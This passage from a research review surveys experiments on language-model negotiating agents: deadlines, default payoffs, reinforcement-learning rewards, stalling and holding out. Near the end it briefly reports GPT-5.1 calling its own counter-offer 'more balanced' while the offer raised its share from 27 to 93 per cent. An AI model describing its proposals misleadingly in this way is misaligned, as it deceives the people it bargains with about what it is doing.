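The agent also needs a way to tell how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) argues that an agent with a fixed time limit should observe the time remaining. Otherwise it can't distinguish an offer in round two from the same offer in round ten, although refusing is much riskier in round ten. A language model that reads the whole conversation can count the messages, so it could in principle learn a limit that its instructions don't mention, if the limit stays the same and the model reaches it often enough.

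### Tactics written by hand

Designers of automated negotiators didn't have to rely on learning to get this behaviour. The negotiation decision functions of the 1990s included tactics that depend only on the clock. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a common form of the rule, which in its simplest version sets the agent's demand in round t at

P_min + (P_max − P_min)(1 − (t/T)^(1/c))

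Here P_max is the opening demand, P_min is the lowest the agent will go, T is the last round and c controls how fast the agent concedes. When c is below 1, the agent makes most of its concessions near the end. Researchers call this a "Boulware" tactic, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and refusing to improve it. When c is above 1, the agent is called a "conceder".

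If A starts at 90 points and will go down to its default of 40, it makes these demands:

| Round | Boulware (c = 0.2) | Steady (c = 1) | Conceder (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| 5 | 88 | 65 | 55 |
| 8 | 74 | 50 | 45 |
| 9 | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With the Boulware tactic, A holds out by barely lowering its demand for the first half of the negotiation, but by the last round it will accept any deal at least as good as its default. A better default raises the demand in the last row, but the timing of the concessions depends on c, which the programmer chooses.

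An opponent that expects such late concessions should wait for them, even if its own default is poor. B gets 10 points if it accepts the Boulware demand in round one and 60 if it accepts in round ten. If payoffs lost 10 per cent of their value each round, those 60 points would still be worth about 23, and against the conceder B would do best to accept in round four. An agent trained against hand-written tactics may therefore learn to wait because its opponents reward waiting, whatever the default.

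Chang trained one neural network to make offers and another to decide when to accept. The networks trained against opponents using time-based tactics, programs that matched the other side's concessions, and copies of themselves. The reward for missing the deadline was zero. The networks learned to exploit the time-based opponents and adapted to different combinations of concession speed and discount factor.

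Chang compares bargaining under a deadline to "cliff walking", a standard exercise in reinforcement learning in which the best path runs along the edge of a cliff. Against a Boulware opponent, the offers get better every round until the deadline, when the payoff drops to zero. During training, agents make some of their moves at random, so one that always waits for the last round will occasionally miss the deadline. This gives it a reason to settle a little earlier. A good default makes the loss smaller. If B could get 60 points in round ten and had a default of 50, it would lose 10 points instead of 60 by missing the deadline.

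*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which Green and Plunkett trained agents on records of eBay bargaining. These later agents also learned to prolong bargaining, and they did better than people partly because they bargained for longer and made more aggressive opening offers.

### Deadlock on the way to better deals

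Before reinforcement learning, language models usually settle too readily. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer based on Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The buyer bargained over 802 products from Amazon price records with a seller that was an untrained copy of the same model. The program did not let the seller sell below cost. The instructions mentioned the six-round limit, and either side could quit earlier.

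The buyer's reward was 1 if it got the product at the seller's cost and 0 if it paid its whole budget. The reward was also 0 if there was no deal, whether somebody quit or time ran out, and there was no penalty for delay. If the buyer proposed a price above its budget, the negotiation ended and it lost a full point.

At first the buyer made opening offers close to its budget, but over the first 12 training steps, of 512 negotiations each, it learned to open much lower. Between steps 12 and 20 it kept arguing for very low prices, and the seller kept refusing. The talks grew longer, and the share that ended in a deal fell to its lowest level. The average reward stopped rising because the failed talks cancelled out the gains from the few very cheap purchases.

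The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered. From step 30 the buyer became more aggressive again, but this time about 90 per cent of negotiations still ended in a deal. In the final test, the buyer made a deal 92 per cent of the time, up from 73 per cent before training. When it made a deal, it captured 84 per cent of the available savings, up from 24 per cent.

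The deadlock was an unsuccessful attempt at holding out. The buyer gained nothing when negotiations failed, so training gave it a reason to stop. If it could always have settled for half of the savings, holding out for 84 per cent would have been better than settling only if it succeeded at least 60 per cent of the time. A no-deal reward of 0.4 would have lowered that threshold to 23 per cent, giving the buyer much less reason to leave the deadlock.

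Liu and colleagues attribute the later success to better persuasion. The buyer may also have learned how far this particular seller would concede. The trained buyer closed only 75 per cent of its negotiations against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller it had not faced in training, while an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91 per cent. The trained buyer still earned the higher reward, so its firmness was profitable despite the extra failures.

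### When training favours closing

Bergemann and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. They trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to buy and sell in negotiations of up to ten rounds. The models first learned to imitate records of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, bargaining with itself, and then trained by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Their reward was their share of the gains from trade if they reached a deal, and zero otherwise.

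After imitation training, the 14-billion-parameter model was a much tougher seller. Its negotiations with GPT-4.1 ended in a deal 49 per cent of the time, down from 97 per cent before training, even though both sides could have gained from a deal in every negotiation. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate to 99 per cent, but the seller's share of the gains fell back to 40 per cent, almost exactly its level before training.

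Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, because closing a deal could earn the model something while walking away always earned zero. The numbers support this explanation for the 14-billion seller. After reinforcement learning, it took 40 per cent of the gains in nearly every negotiation, for an average of about 0.40. After imitation alone, sellers took between 51 and 68 per cent of the gains in the deals they closed, depending on the item's price and the opponent. At a deal rate of 49 per cent, that averages at most 0.34, so the seller earned more by closing more often.

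The same explanation doesn't work for the 8-billion-parameter model as a buyer. After imitation, it closed 70 per cent of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 and took 41 per cent of the gains in those deals, or about 28 per cent on average across all negotiations. After reinforcement learning, its share in closed deals fell to 20 per cent, so it would have earned less even if it had closed every deal. This should not have happened if it was getting better at earning the reward for deals. Deals contributed at most 1 point to a maximum reward of 2.5, and the rest depended on valid commands and consistent offers. Training may have improved these while making the model worse at bargaining, though the experiment was a pilot and did not test this.

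The reward also gave the models no reason to prefer no deal to a bad one, since a seller received zero for the outcome whether it accepted less than its own limit or walked away. In negotiations where no price suited both sides, the 8-billion-parameter seller accepted a loss 4 per cent of the time before training and 0.5 per cent or less after imitation. After reinforcement learning, it did so in 4 per cent of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 and 6.5 per cent of those with o3-mini, an opponent it had not trained against. The 14-billion-parameter seller almost never accepted a loss.

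Leaving a valuable default out of the reward could also teach an agent to agree too readily, the opposite of stalling. It might accept a deal worth 30 points when its owner would get 40 without one.

Long negotiations were also difficult to train on, because each round added roughly 1,100 tokens (pieces of text) to what the model had to read, and training could handle only 16,000. When a negotiation exceeded that limit, the program ended it with a reward of zero and kept it from having much effect on the model. This prevented errors in training, but the model learned least from some of its longest negotiations.

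### Better terms without longer talks

An agent can learn to bargain harder without learning to stall. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models, with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, to sell contracts with seven to ten terms. They tested every seller on the same 1,152 negotiations with two buyers not used in its training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

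The seller could only accept or make a counter-offer, so it could reach "no deal" only by talking until the limit of 12 rounds, or 24 turns. The reward discouraged this, which makes an otherwise good setting less useful for studying stalling. The seller lost 0.3 points if there was no deal, while even the worst possible contract scored zero. Talks that went past round nine also brought a small penalty, which reached 0.05 by round 12.

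Neither side's instructions mentioned the 12-round limit. The test instructions did show the turn number and told both sides to converge from turn 16. In training, after its first turn, the seller saw only the buyer's replies, so it could have learned about the limit only by reaching it.

The table shows how often the sellers made a deal and how many turns they took on average. The last column is for training with triple the learning rate, so each training step changed the model more.

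| Seller | Before training | Standard training | Tripled learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 94%, 11.9 turns | 91%, 12.8 turns | 95%, 11.9 turns |
| 4.5 billion | 99.7%, 12.2 turns | 99.7%, 11.7 turns | 100%, 11.4 turns |
| 12 billion | 100%, 11.8 turns | 99.8%, 12.3 turns | 99.9%, 11.2 turns |
| 31 billion | 100%, 10.3 turns | 100%, 10.7 turns | 100%, 7.3 turns |

The largest seller most clearly got better terms than before while finishing sooner. With the tripled rate, its average score rose from 0.54 to 0.62 and its negotiations became three turns shorter. It named specific terms in its first message almost every time, up from about a quarter of the time before training. Tabacof and Joglekar can't tell whether these openings caused the better results, but the seller didn't need to stall to get them.

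Late deals did not become consistently more common either. Before training, between 4 and 20 per cent of the sellers' deals came at turn 16 or later. Training at the standard and tripled learning rates changed this share by between −7.5 and +5 percentage points.

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the 2.3-billion-parameter model as a seller at ten times the standard learning rate, and it behaved differently from the others. Its share of late deals rose by 13 percentage points, its deal rate fell to 88 per cent, and its negotiations lasted 14.4 turns on average. In failed negotiations, it repeated much the same refusal in all 12 of its turns.

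The seller lost 0.3 points if there was no deal, so it was at most holding out for better terms. It gained 0.11 points per negotiation against GPT-5.6-Terra and had no detectable gain against Claude Sonnet 5. It had trained only against GPT models, so it had probably learned that such buyers tend to give in. It was also malfunctioning to some extent. In 92 per cent of its turns, its message to the buyer contained a stray piece of code, and it sometimes sent phrases with blanks it should have filled in.

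The larger sellers' results are poor evidence about what a better default would do. With the tripled rate, each seller had practised on about 7,200 negotiations by the time of the test. If one in a thousand failed, as in the 12-billion seller's test results, the seller would have received the penalty only about seven times, so replacing it with a bonus might have made little difference, at least at first. Tabacof and Joglekar also trained each version only once, so some of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

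Microsoft researchers Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model in more varied settings and also found slower concessions without much longer talks. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, they used a method they call SocialRL to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to divide goods, agree on job terms, haggle over prices and schedule meetings.

In one example, the model's target price was $209 for an item listed at $275. Before training, it opened at its target and paid $275. After training, it offered $150, then $165, turned down $250 and bought the item for $190. On average, trained buyers in this setting were still at about their target price by their fourth offer, while untrained buyers had conceded nearly half the gap between their target and the listing price. But the average negotiation lengthened only from 4.1 turns to 4.6, and the job negotiations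 became shorter.

The scheduling task was closer to a choice between a poor deal and no deal. Hua and colleagues compared a model trained on scheduling with one trained only on haggling. The scheduling model arranged meetings less often (74 per cent against 92) but got the best available time more often (38 per cent against 16). The reward was zero for both the worst available time and no meeting. The model therefore lost nothing by refusing the worst time and might get a better one, just as an agent with a no-deal reward of 0.5 loses nothing by refusing an offer of 0.5.

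### What failure was worth

The four experiments used different models, opponents and tasks, so comparing their deal rates can't isolate the effect of the no-deal reward. The table instead compares the incentives in each experiment.

| Experiment | When time runs out | Charge for delay | Can the agent leave early? | Main change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | None | Yes, for 0 | Deadlock, then better terms and more deals |
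| Tabacof and Joglekar | −0.3 | Up to 0.05 after round nine | No | Better terms, usually in about the same time |
| Bergemann and colleagues | 0 for the outcome | None | Yes, for 0 | The toughness learned by imitation disappeared |
| Hua and colleagues | 0 | None | In some tasks, for a payoff set by the task | Slower concessions and more refusals |

A reward of zero for no deal does not always mean that the default is worthless. Liu and colleagues' buyer earned points only for what it saved compared with its budget. If its owner could buy the same product elsewhere for $50, the budget should be $50, and zero would then be the right reward for no deal. In the example with 100 points, we could give A 40 for no deal and 65 for a 65–35 division, or 0 and 25. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change what A should do, but it is a mistake to count a deal in full and the default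 as zero.

The payoff for no deal is therefore more informative when compared with the available offers than on its own. Tabacof and Joglekar made reaching no deal worse than every possible contract. In the scheduling task, it was as good as the worst meeting. Liu and colleagues made it as good as a purchase at the top of the buyer's budget, so a buyer whose seller demanded nearly the whole budget had little to lose by refusing. An agent with a favourable default is in a similar position when the other side offers only slightly more than that default. The deadlock in Liu and colleagues' experiment is thus indirect evidence that training can produce long refusals when an agent loses little by not agreeing, and that a learning agent can get past them.

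None of these agents could earn more by letting the deadline pass than by leaving immediately. About 35 per cent of the negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues generated had no price that suited both sides, so the best result was no deal. But the model received zero whether it quit in the first round or the tenth. In some of Hua and colleagues' tasks, the model had a reason to leave early, because walking out earned it the outside option set by the task, while running out of time earned it nothing.

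We can use the trained agents' results to estimate when refusing deals would have scored higher. With the actual penalty of 0.3 for ending without a deal, Tabacof and Joglekar's most stubborn seller scored 0.473, and the same model trained at the tripled rate scored 0.460, a difference that could be chance. If ending without a deal had earned 0.4 instead, they would have scored about 0.56 and 0.50 in the same negotiations. For Bergemann and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter seller, a no-deal reward somewhere between 0.13 and 0.30 would have made the toughness it learned by imitation as profitable as closing nearly every deal. Modest no-deal rewards could therefore change which behaviour training favours.

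These estimates assume that both sides would otherwise have behaved the same. An agent trained with a reward of 0.4 for failure might demand more and fail more often. If its opponent had information about the default, the opponent might also make a better offer early, as Nash's division would suggest. In all three GRPO experiments, the opponents were models that did not learn during training and had no information about what the trained agent would receive without a deal.

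## Do language models track the deadline and use a favourable default?

A single sentence in a language model's instructions can set its default, for example that it will receive 40 points if nobody has signed by the end of round ten. To profit from this default by waiting, the model must track the deadline, notice when an offer is worth less than 40 points, and refuse such offers even if the talks then fail. Experiments have mostly tested these requirements separately, and often in negotiations where the model got nothing if the talks failed.

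### Talks that run out of time

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested how well models track time in a negotiation between a hiring manager and a job candidate. Two copies of the same model had to settle seven terms. Each kept its own table of points secret, and each could end the talks at any time and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

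The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate a spoken conversation, the program deducted the time it would take to say each message at 150 words a minute, so an average message of 93 words used 37 seconds. The instructions explained this rule. Every pair learned the total time at the start, and some also saw the number of seconds left whenever a message arrived.

The table shows how often the negotiations ended in a deal. The model was the version of GPT-5.1 that ran ChatGPT in November 2025. Each figure for a single time limit comes from 100 negotiations.

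| Time limit | Total time only | With a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All three | 4% | 32% |

The countdown barely affected the offers. With or without it, first offers were worth about 20,000 points to the two sides together, more than twice the 9,000 points their alternatives were worth. But agents that could see the countdown had about six times the odds of accepting an offer of the same value. Without it, agents kept making counter-offers until there was no time left to answer them.

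The same model did not have this trouble when the limit was a number of messages. When pairs could exchange between five and nine messages, about as many as the timed pairs exchanged, they reached a deal in 98 to 100 per cent of negotiations. The few failures happened because an agent took its alternative, never because the pair ran out of messages.

A missed deadline can look like stalling when the agent has only lost track of time. In either case, the record shows an agent that turned down reasonable offers, kept talking politely and never signed. If the agent also had a good default, most readers would conclude that it had been waiting for that default. Showing the agent a clock helps to distinguish the two explanations. An agent that is stalling should refuse just as firmly when it can see that the deadline is close, whereas an agent that has lost track of time should accept more often.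 Sehgal and colleagues' agents accepted more often when they could see a clock, so they were probably not trying to let the time run out. Some may have been holding out for better terms and misjudged how long they had.

Losing track of time doesn't fully explain the failures, however. With the countdown, the agents knew exactly how long they had and still failed in two-thirds of the talks. Sehgal and colleagues also tried replacing the countdown with a fixed reminder that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act urgently. The reminder didn't include the time left, yet it produced more deals than the countdown did. They conclude that the model has difficulty adapting its strategy to time pressure. But the reminder was also an instruction to hurry, which the model may simply have followed.

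Agents had to claim the alternative worth 4,500 points, as it was not awarded automatically at the deadline. An agent that ran out of time had claimed neither the alternative nor a deal. But the instructions specified no payoff for running out of time, so an agent may have assumed that the other candidate or employer would still be available afterwards. Wittbrodt's absentminded negotiator gains slightly from losing track of the date, but these agents mostly just lost the deal.

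Other models did better or worse for reasons that may have little to do with tracking time. GPT-4.1 reached a deal in 45 per cent of talks without a countdown and 72 per cent with one, the highest rates in the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged no more than 4 per cent in any setting. GPT-5 pairs exchanged only two or three messages before time ran out, very few for settling seven terms. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached a deal in about 31 per cent of talks with or without a countdown, but almost never did so with its reasoning switched on, because the reasoning used up most of the time. The effect of the countdown was clearly larger than chance in only five of the ten comparisons.

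The deadlines also mattered mainly because of the rule about speaking time. When the researchers removed that rule, a countdown raised the deal rate from 1 to 84 per cent under a 30-second limit, but with 120 seconds or more every pair reached a deal with or without a countdown. Two software agents that message each other at full speed will therefore seldom miss a deadline by accident. The risk is greater when an agent has to wait for a slow reply, such as one from a person.

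The deal rates may not apply to current models, because the newest model Sehgal and colleagues tested was GPT-5.1 and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. A developer can also avoid most of the problem by adding the remaining time to each message.

### Longer talks than a rational negotiator needs

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* calculates how long its negotiation should take, which helps in judging whether an agent is slow. In its simulated supply chain, a supplier makes a product for $30 a unit and a retailer sells it for $60. The retailer knows whether to expect sales of about 80 units or about 40, while the supplier considers both equally likely. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Payoffs shrink with each round at a rate both sides know.

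If the retailer opens, a rational pair agrees in round one, because the quantity the retailer asks for reveals how much it expects to sell. If the supplier opens, a retailer with high demand accepts immediately, and one with low demand makes a counter-offer that the supplier accepts in round two. The average is 1.25 rounds.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of themselves. The 2,160 negotiations took 2.98 rounds on average. The table groups the models by capability and gives their share of the possible gains before any deduction for delay.

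| Models | Rounds | Talks ending in a deal | Share of possible gains | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 100% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 2.93 | 99.9% | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 2.75 | 96.8% | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The most capable models took the longest, and the delay reduced their payoffs. When both sides' payoffs lost 10 per cent of their value each round, pairs lost about a quarter of the possible gains, compared with 2.5 per cent for the rational pair. Much of the delay seems to have come from searching for a suitable deal. When models made the first offer as the supplier, they proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between 80 and 40. That quantity suited neither kind of retailer, so the two sides had to correct it later.

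In a further experiment, the researchers removed discounting from both the instructions and the payoffs. The talks grew from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, with increases at every level of capability. This is sensible, since delay no longer reduced the payoffs. It is more surprising that the average pair still left about six of the ten rounds unused, when they could have held out until the deadline without penalty. Gneezy and colleagues' human proposers mostly waited until the last seconds, although they had a clearer reason to do so in their game.

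In the main experiment, only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations ran out of rounds. The most capable models took extra time, but none of their negotiations ran out of rounds. Since the default was zero, they would have gained nothing by letting the deadline pass.

### Signs of holding out

Some of the delay did accompany better terms. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the talks took 2.46 rounds and the buyer got 35 per cent of the gains. When they swapped roles, the talks took 2.03 rounds and the buyer got 52 per cent. The seller's average profit was $931 in the first pairing and $680 in the second. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* attributes this to GPT-5.2's willingness to hold out as a seller. But the buyer also changed between the pairings, so GPT-5-mini may also have been slower to reach a good deal as a buyer.

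Long negotiations are not a reliable sign of tough bargaining. Qwen3-Max averaged 3.75 rounds when it bargained with a copy of itself, the most of any model, but it kept only 27 per cent of the gains as a seller against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The timing of concessions within a negotiation would be more informative than the number of rounds. An agent waiting for its default should barely move from start to finish, whereas one that is holding out should concede late if the other side doesn't. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits an S-shaped curve to each negotiator's offers to measure when concessions come and how rigid the offers are. It uses these measures to compare four language models with people, and includes scenarios that give one side more power than the other.

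The supply-chain study also tested whether models use the stronger bargaining position that comes from greater patience. When the supplier was much more patient than the retailer, theory predicted that the retailer would get about 13 per cent of the gains, and models in that role got 40 per cent. When the retailer was much more patient, the prediction was about 91 per cent, and the models got 71. The retailer's share therefore moved in the right direction, but only about 40 per cent as far as theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich similarly found that people responded about half as strongly as they should have to a change in their default. If models treat a better default as they treat greater patience, they will ask for somewhat better terms but leave much of their advantage unused.

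These levels of patience were numbers in the instructions, so an owner could set them to differ from its true costs. For example, a firm that loses a lot of money from delay could tell its agent that waiting costs almost nothing. Misstating them did not always help. When delay cost the firm little, every model did best on average as a seller if the instructions gave the true figure, but five of the nine did better as buyers if the instructions made them less patient than the firm was.

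By contrast, instructions about bargaining style had little effect in Anthropic's market experiments, possibly because telling an agent to be aggressive doesn't change its payoffs the way a discount factor does. A default also changes payoffs, which suggests that an agent would respond to a default stated in its instructions.

### Patience in a large tournament

Bergemann and colleagues, who ran the training experiments in the previous section, also ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model. Neither side knew the other's limit or whether any price would suit both, and both earned zero if they failed to reach a deal.

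The most successful model got the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to reach an agreement. More generally, ambitious opening offers, measured concessions and patience went together with larger shares and more deals. The most accommodating model had the lowest share and the lowest deal rate as a buyer.

Patience can help the buyer in this setting because the buyer does not know the seller's cost. A patient buyer starts with a low offer, which a seller with low costs may accept, and raises it only after a refusal. It therefore pays high prices only to the sellers that need them, while a buyer that moves quickly to a generous offer pays every seller the same high price. People seem to benefit from patience too. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient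 buyers paid less.

The tournament can't isolate the effect of patience, because the models that conceded slowly also tended to open ambitiously, and five models are too few to separate the two. But it does show that slow concessions need not lead to failure. The patient models weren't waiting for a default. A default of zero would have been their worst acceptable outcome, and they reached it less often than the other models did.

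A tournament result also depends on which models take part. If every owner chose the most patient model, stubborn agents would meet more often and patience might be less of an advantage. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, addresses this problem by treating each language model as a strategy that an owner could choose for dividing a set of items. It estimates how well each model does against the others and looks for equilibria, in which no owner would gain by switching to another model. With a favourable default added, the same method could show whether owners would choose models that wait.

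### Using the last offer

When both sides know each other's limits and delay carries no penalty, the party that can make the last offer should get almost all the gains from a deal. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tests this on ten recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Each model bargained with a copy of itself over the price of a single item. The pair could exchange two, four or six messages, and the final message could only accept or refuse. If they reached no deal, both sides got nothing, although every negotiation had a price that would have suited both.

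With six messages, the side that opens can make offers in messages one, three and five, so it also makes the last offer. Its position is as strong as in a two-message negotiation, where it makes the only offer. It could ask for an impossible price twice and then demand nearly all the gains in message five.

The table shows the better-off side's approximate share of the gains in completed deals when both sides had full information. The percentages are converted from Erdogan and colleagues' average scores for how evenly the pairs divided the gains.

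| Model | Two messages | Six messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 64% |

These models took nearly all the gains when they had a single offer, but shared them much more evenly when they had three offers. Grok 4.7 came closer to the theory. Even with six messages, its sellers got 98.7 per cent of the gains when they opened and only 17.4 per cent when the buyer did.

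GPT-5.1 gives the clearest sign in these experiments that a prompted model can use a deadline to its advantage. In six-message negotiations, it made the last possible offer in 57 per cent of cases with full information, and in 17 per cent when each side knew only that a deal was possible. The size of its last demands is better evidence than their timing, because a pair can reach the fifth message just by failing to agree earlier. In about three-quarters of its last offers with full information, GPT-5.1 asked for a larger share than in its previous proposal. A negotiator that was merely slow to find a deal would be expected to concede at that point. Asking for more is consistent with saving the toughest demand until the other side can no longer make a counteroffer.

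That figure covers only 17 negotiations, all between copies of one model. GPT-5.1 gained nothing if the talks failed, so it was at most holding out for a better deal, not stalling to reach a favourable default. But it could evidently count the messages, and a model would need no other sense of time to track a default that takes effect after a fixed number of them.

Full information also made several models demand more in Erdogan and colleagues' other markets. In one, two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. When each agent saw the other's exact values rather than only which good the other preferred, GPT-6 Sol's pairs achieved 91 per cent of the possible gains instead of 98. They made more counter-offers that increased one side's gain but reduced the total. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with the exact values, achieving 86 per cent instead of 72.

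In another market, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Full information reduced the gains from 95 to 64 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97 to 62 per cent for Grok 4.7, because buyers offered less, sellers asked for more, and many pairs missed profitable trades. Nobody could stall with only one bid each, but the result is still relevant because it shows that some current models will risk getting nothing for the chance of a better price. With a good default, they would lose less if they failed to trade.

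A model's messages are a poor guide to what it is trying to do. In one negotiation, GPT-5.1 called a counter-offer "more balanced" although the offer raised the model's own share from 27 to 93 per cent. The other agent objected, and the two settled on a more even division.

### Comparing an offer with a known default

None of the experiments so far gave one side a valuable default that took effect automatically. Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) studied a game with such defaults but no time limit. The open model Qwen3-Next-80B bargained on behalf of three groups, with a separate representative for each, and its instructions were to earn that group as many points as possible. After the first representative had requested a plan, the second selected one plan for a vote by all three. If any of them voted no, each group received a fallback payoff that everyone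 knew in advance.

The table gives the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan proposed | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| An unused compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| The fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer chose the plan that would have given its own group 77 points. The requesting group would have received 33 points instead of its fallback of 42, so its representative voted no. The proposer's group ended up with 41 points when it could have had 57.

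Ali's final experiment produced 120 offers. The representatives approved all 37 that made every group better off. The other 83 would each have left one group worse off, and that group's representative vetoed every one. This is good evidence that, under favourable conditions, a language model can refuse a deal worth less than its default. Each representative saw its payoff from the offer next to its default payoff, so it only had to compare two numbers. Ali had also selected this model using a screening test that included the same kind of vote, and a smaller model had failed that test.

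The model was much worse at taking the other groups' defaults into account. The instructions reminded proposers that their plan needed three yes votes, but without further help they chose a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 of 60 games. Picking at random would have chosen one about half the time. When proposers also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, they chose one that benefited everyone in 31 of 60 games. GPT-4.1 had similar trouble in an earlier study with larger menus, where it put a compromise to a final unanimous vote in only 2 of 24 cases.

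Making offers that the other side is bound to refuse can be a sign that an AI agent is waiting for the default, but Ali's proposers made such offers most of the time even though they lost points whenever the fallback took effect. A researcher who sees these offers should therefore check whether the agent gains when negotiations fail and whether it has understood what the other side would accept.

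### Deals worse than no deal

Some models make the opposite mistake to stalling and sign deals that leave them worse off than no deal. In the supply-chain experiment, nearly all the loss-making deals involved the three least capable models, and two of these, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for most of them. GPT-4o-mini pairs signed such a deal in 36 per cent of negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B pairs in 20 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are also the only two of the nine models that do not reason at length before they answer.

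Every agent had instructions to reject a loss, so these agents were not choosing to be generous. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from selling the goods. The buyer's calculation is harder than the seller's because the buyer has to allow for uncertain demand, while the seller only has to cover its costs.

Stronger models also sometimes make this mistake. Bergemann and colleagues report that leading models accept deals that lose them money and fail to walk away when no price suits both sides. In Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer worse than no trade in 8.9 per cent of cases when it knew nothing specific about the other side's limit, and in 5.6 per cent when it knew only whether a deal was possible. It never did so when it knew the other side's exact limit. This is odd because it needed only its own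 limit, which it always knew, to reject a loss. Perhaps seeing both limits made it more likely to calculate what each side would gain.

A model that makes this mistake is unlikely to wait for a favourable default. It may be even more likely to accept a deal that is worth something but less than a good default, because the deal still looks like a gain. All these results come from negotiations where the default was worth zero, so they do not show how often models would give up a more valuable default.

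### Knowing more without getting more

A party with a good default benefits most if it also knows how badly the other side needs a deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that a model may understand what the other side wants and still gain nothing from it. A buyer and a seller, both copies of Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's preferences. The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

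Informed agents understood the lists, and by the middle of the negotiation they had correctly identified most of the other side's priorities in their written reasoning. But when only the seller had the information, its average result fell from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible contract) to 1 (the best), while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The seller apparently used the list to find out how to please the buyer.

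Sellers generally moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. Agents rarely gained on their own priorities at the same time as they made a concession. Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by requiring both agents to name something to ask for in return before each offer. Deals between informed agents became no more efficient, and 20 per cent of the negotiations failed, compared with 13 per cent without this requirement.

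The final price of a car depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on how much the two sides cared about price. An agent with a strong default might therefore gain more from an ambitious opening offer than from delaying, at least against these models.

Between 12 and 22 per cent of negotiations in the main experiment ended without a deal. Neither side could gain from this, because the researchers made each side's default worth the same as its worst possible contract. The failure rate was highest when only the seller was informed, but this may be due to chance. When the researchers ran the version without any information twice, with 100 negotiations each time, the failure rates were 13 and 5 per cent.

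### Unable or unwilling?

A prompted model that does not stall may be unable to recognise when waiting would benefit it, or it may recognise this and settle anyway. The first explanation fits some older and smaller models well. A model will not make good use of a default if it cannot work out whether a contract loses money, and it cannot plan around a deadline that it misses by accident.

This explanation is weaker for the leading models. GPT-5 performed at least as well as trained business-school students in *PieArena*, and GPT-5.1 could keep count of messages. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games, reports that more capable models create larger joint gains and take more from weaker opponents. As models improve, more of them will probably be able to hold out for better terms.

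Some models may still prefer to reach an agreement. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the early stages of training reward fluent and agreeable text, which does not suit hard bargaining. An experiment's instructions can strengthen this preference. Sehgal and colleagues told the hiring manager to maximise its points, but also to hire the candidate and aim for a signed offer. An agent that followed those instructions would try to avoid the default even if it were excellent.

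GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were willing to take almost everything when they had only one offer. With three offers, they may have failed to work back from the last one, or the longer conversation may have made them more inclined to compromise. The results for the last offer are consistent with both explanations. Grok 4.7's sellers kept nearly all the gains when they opened a six-message negotiation, so a prompted model can do this without special training.

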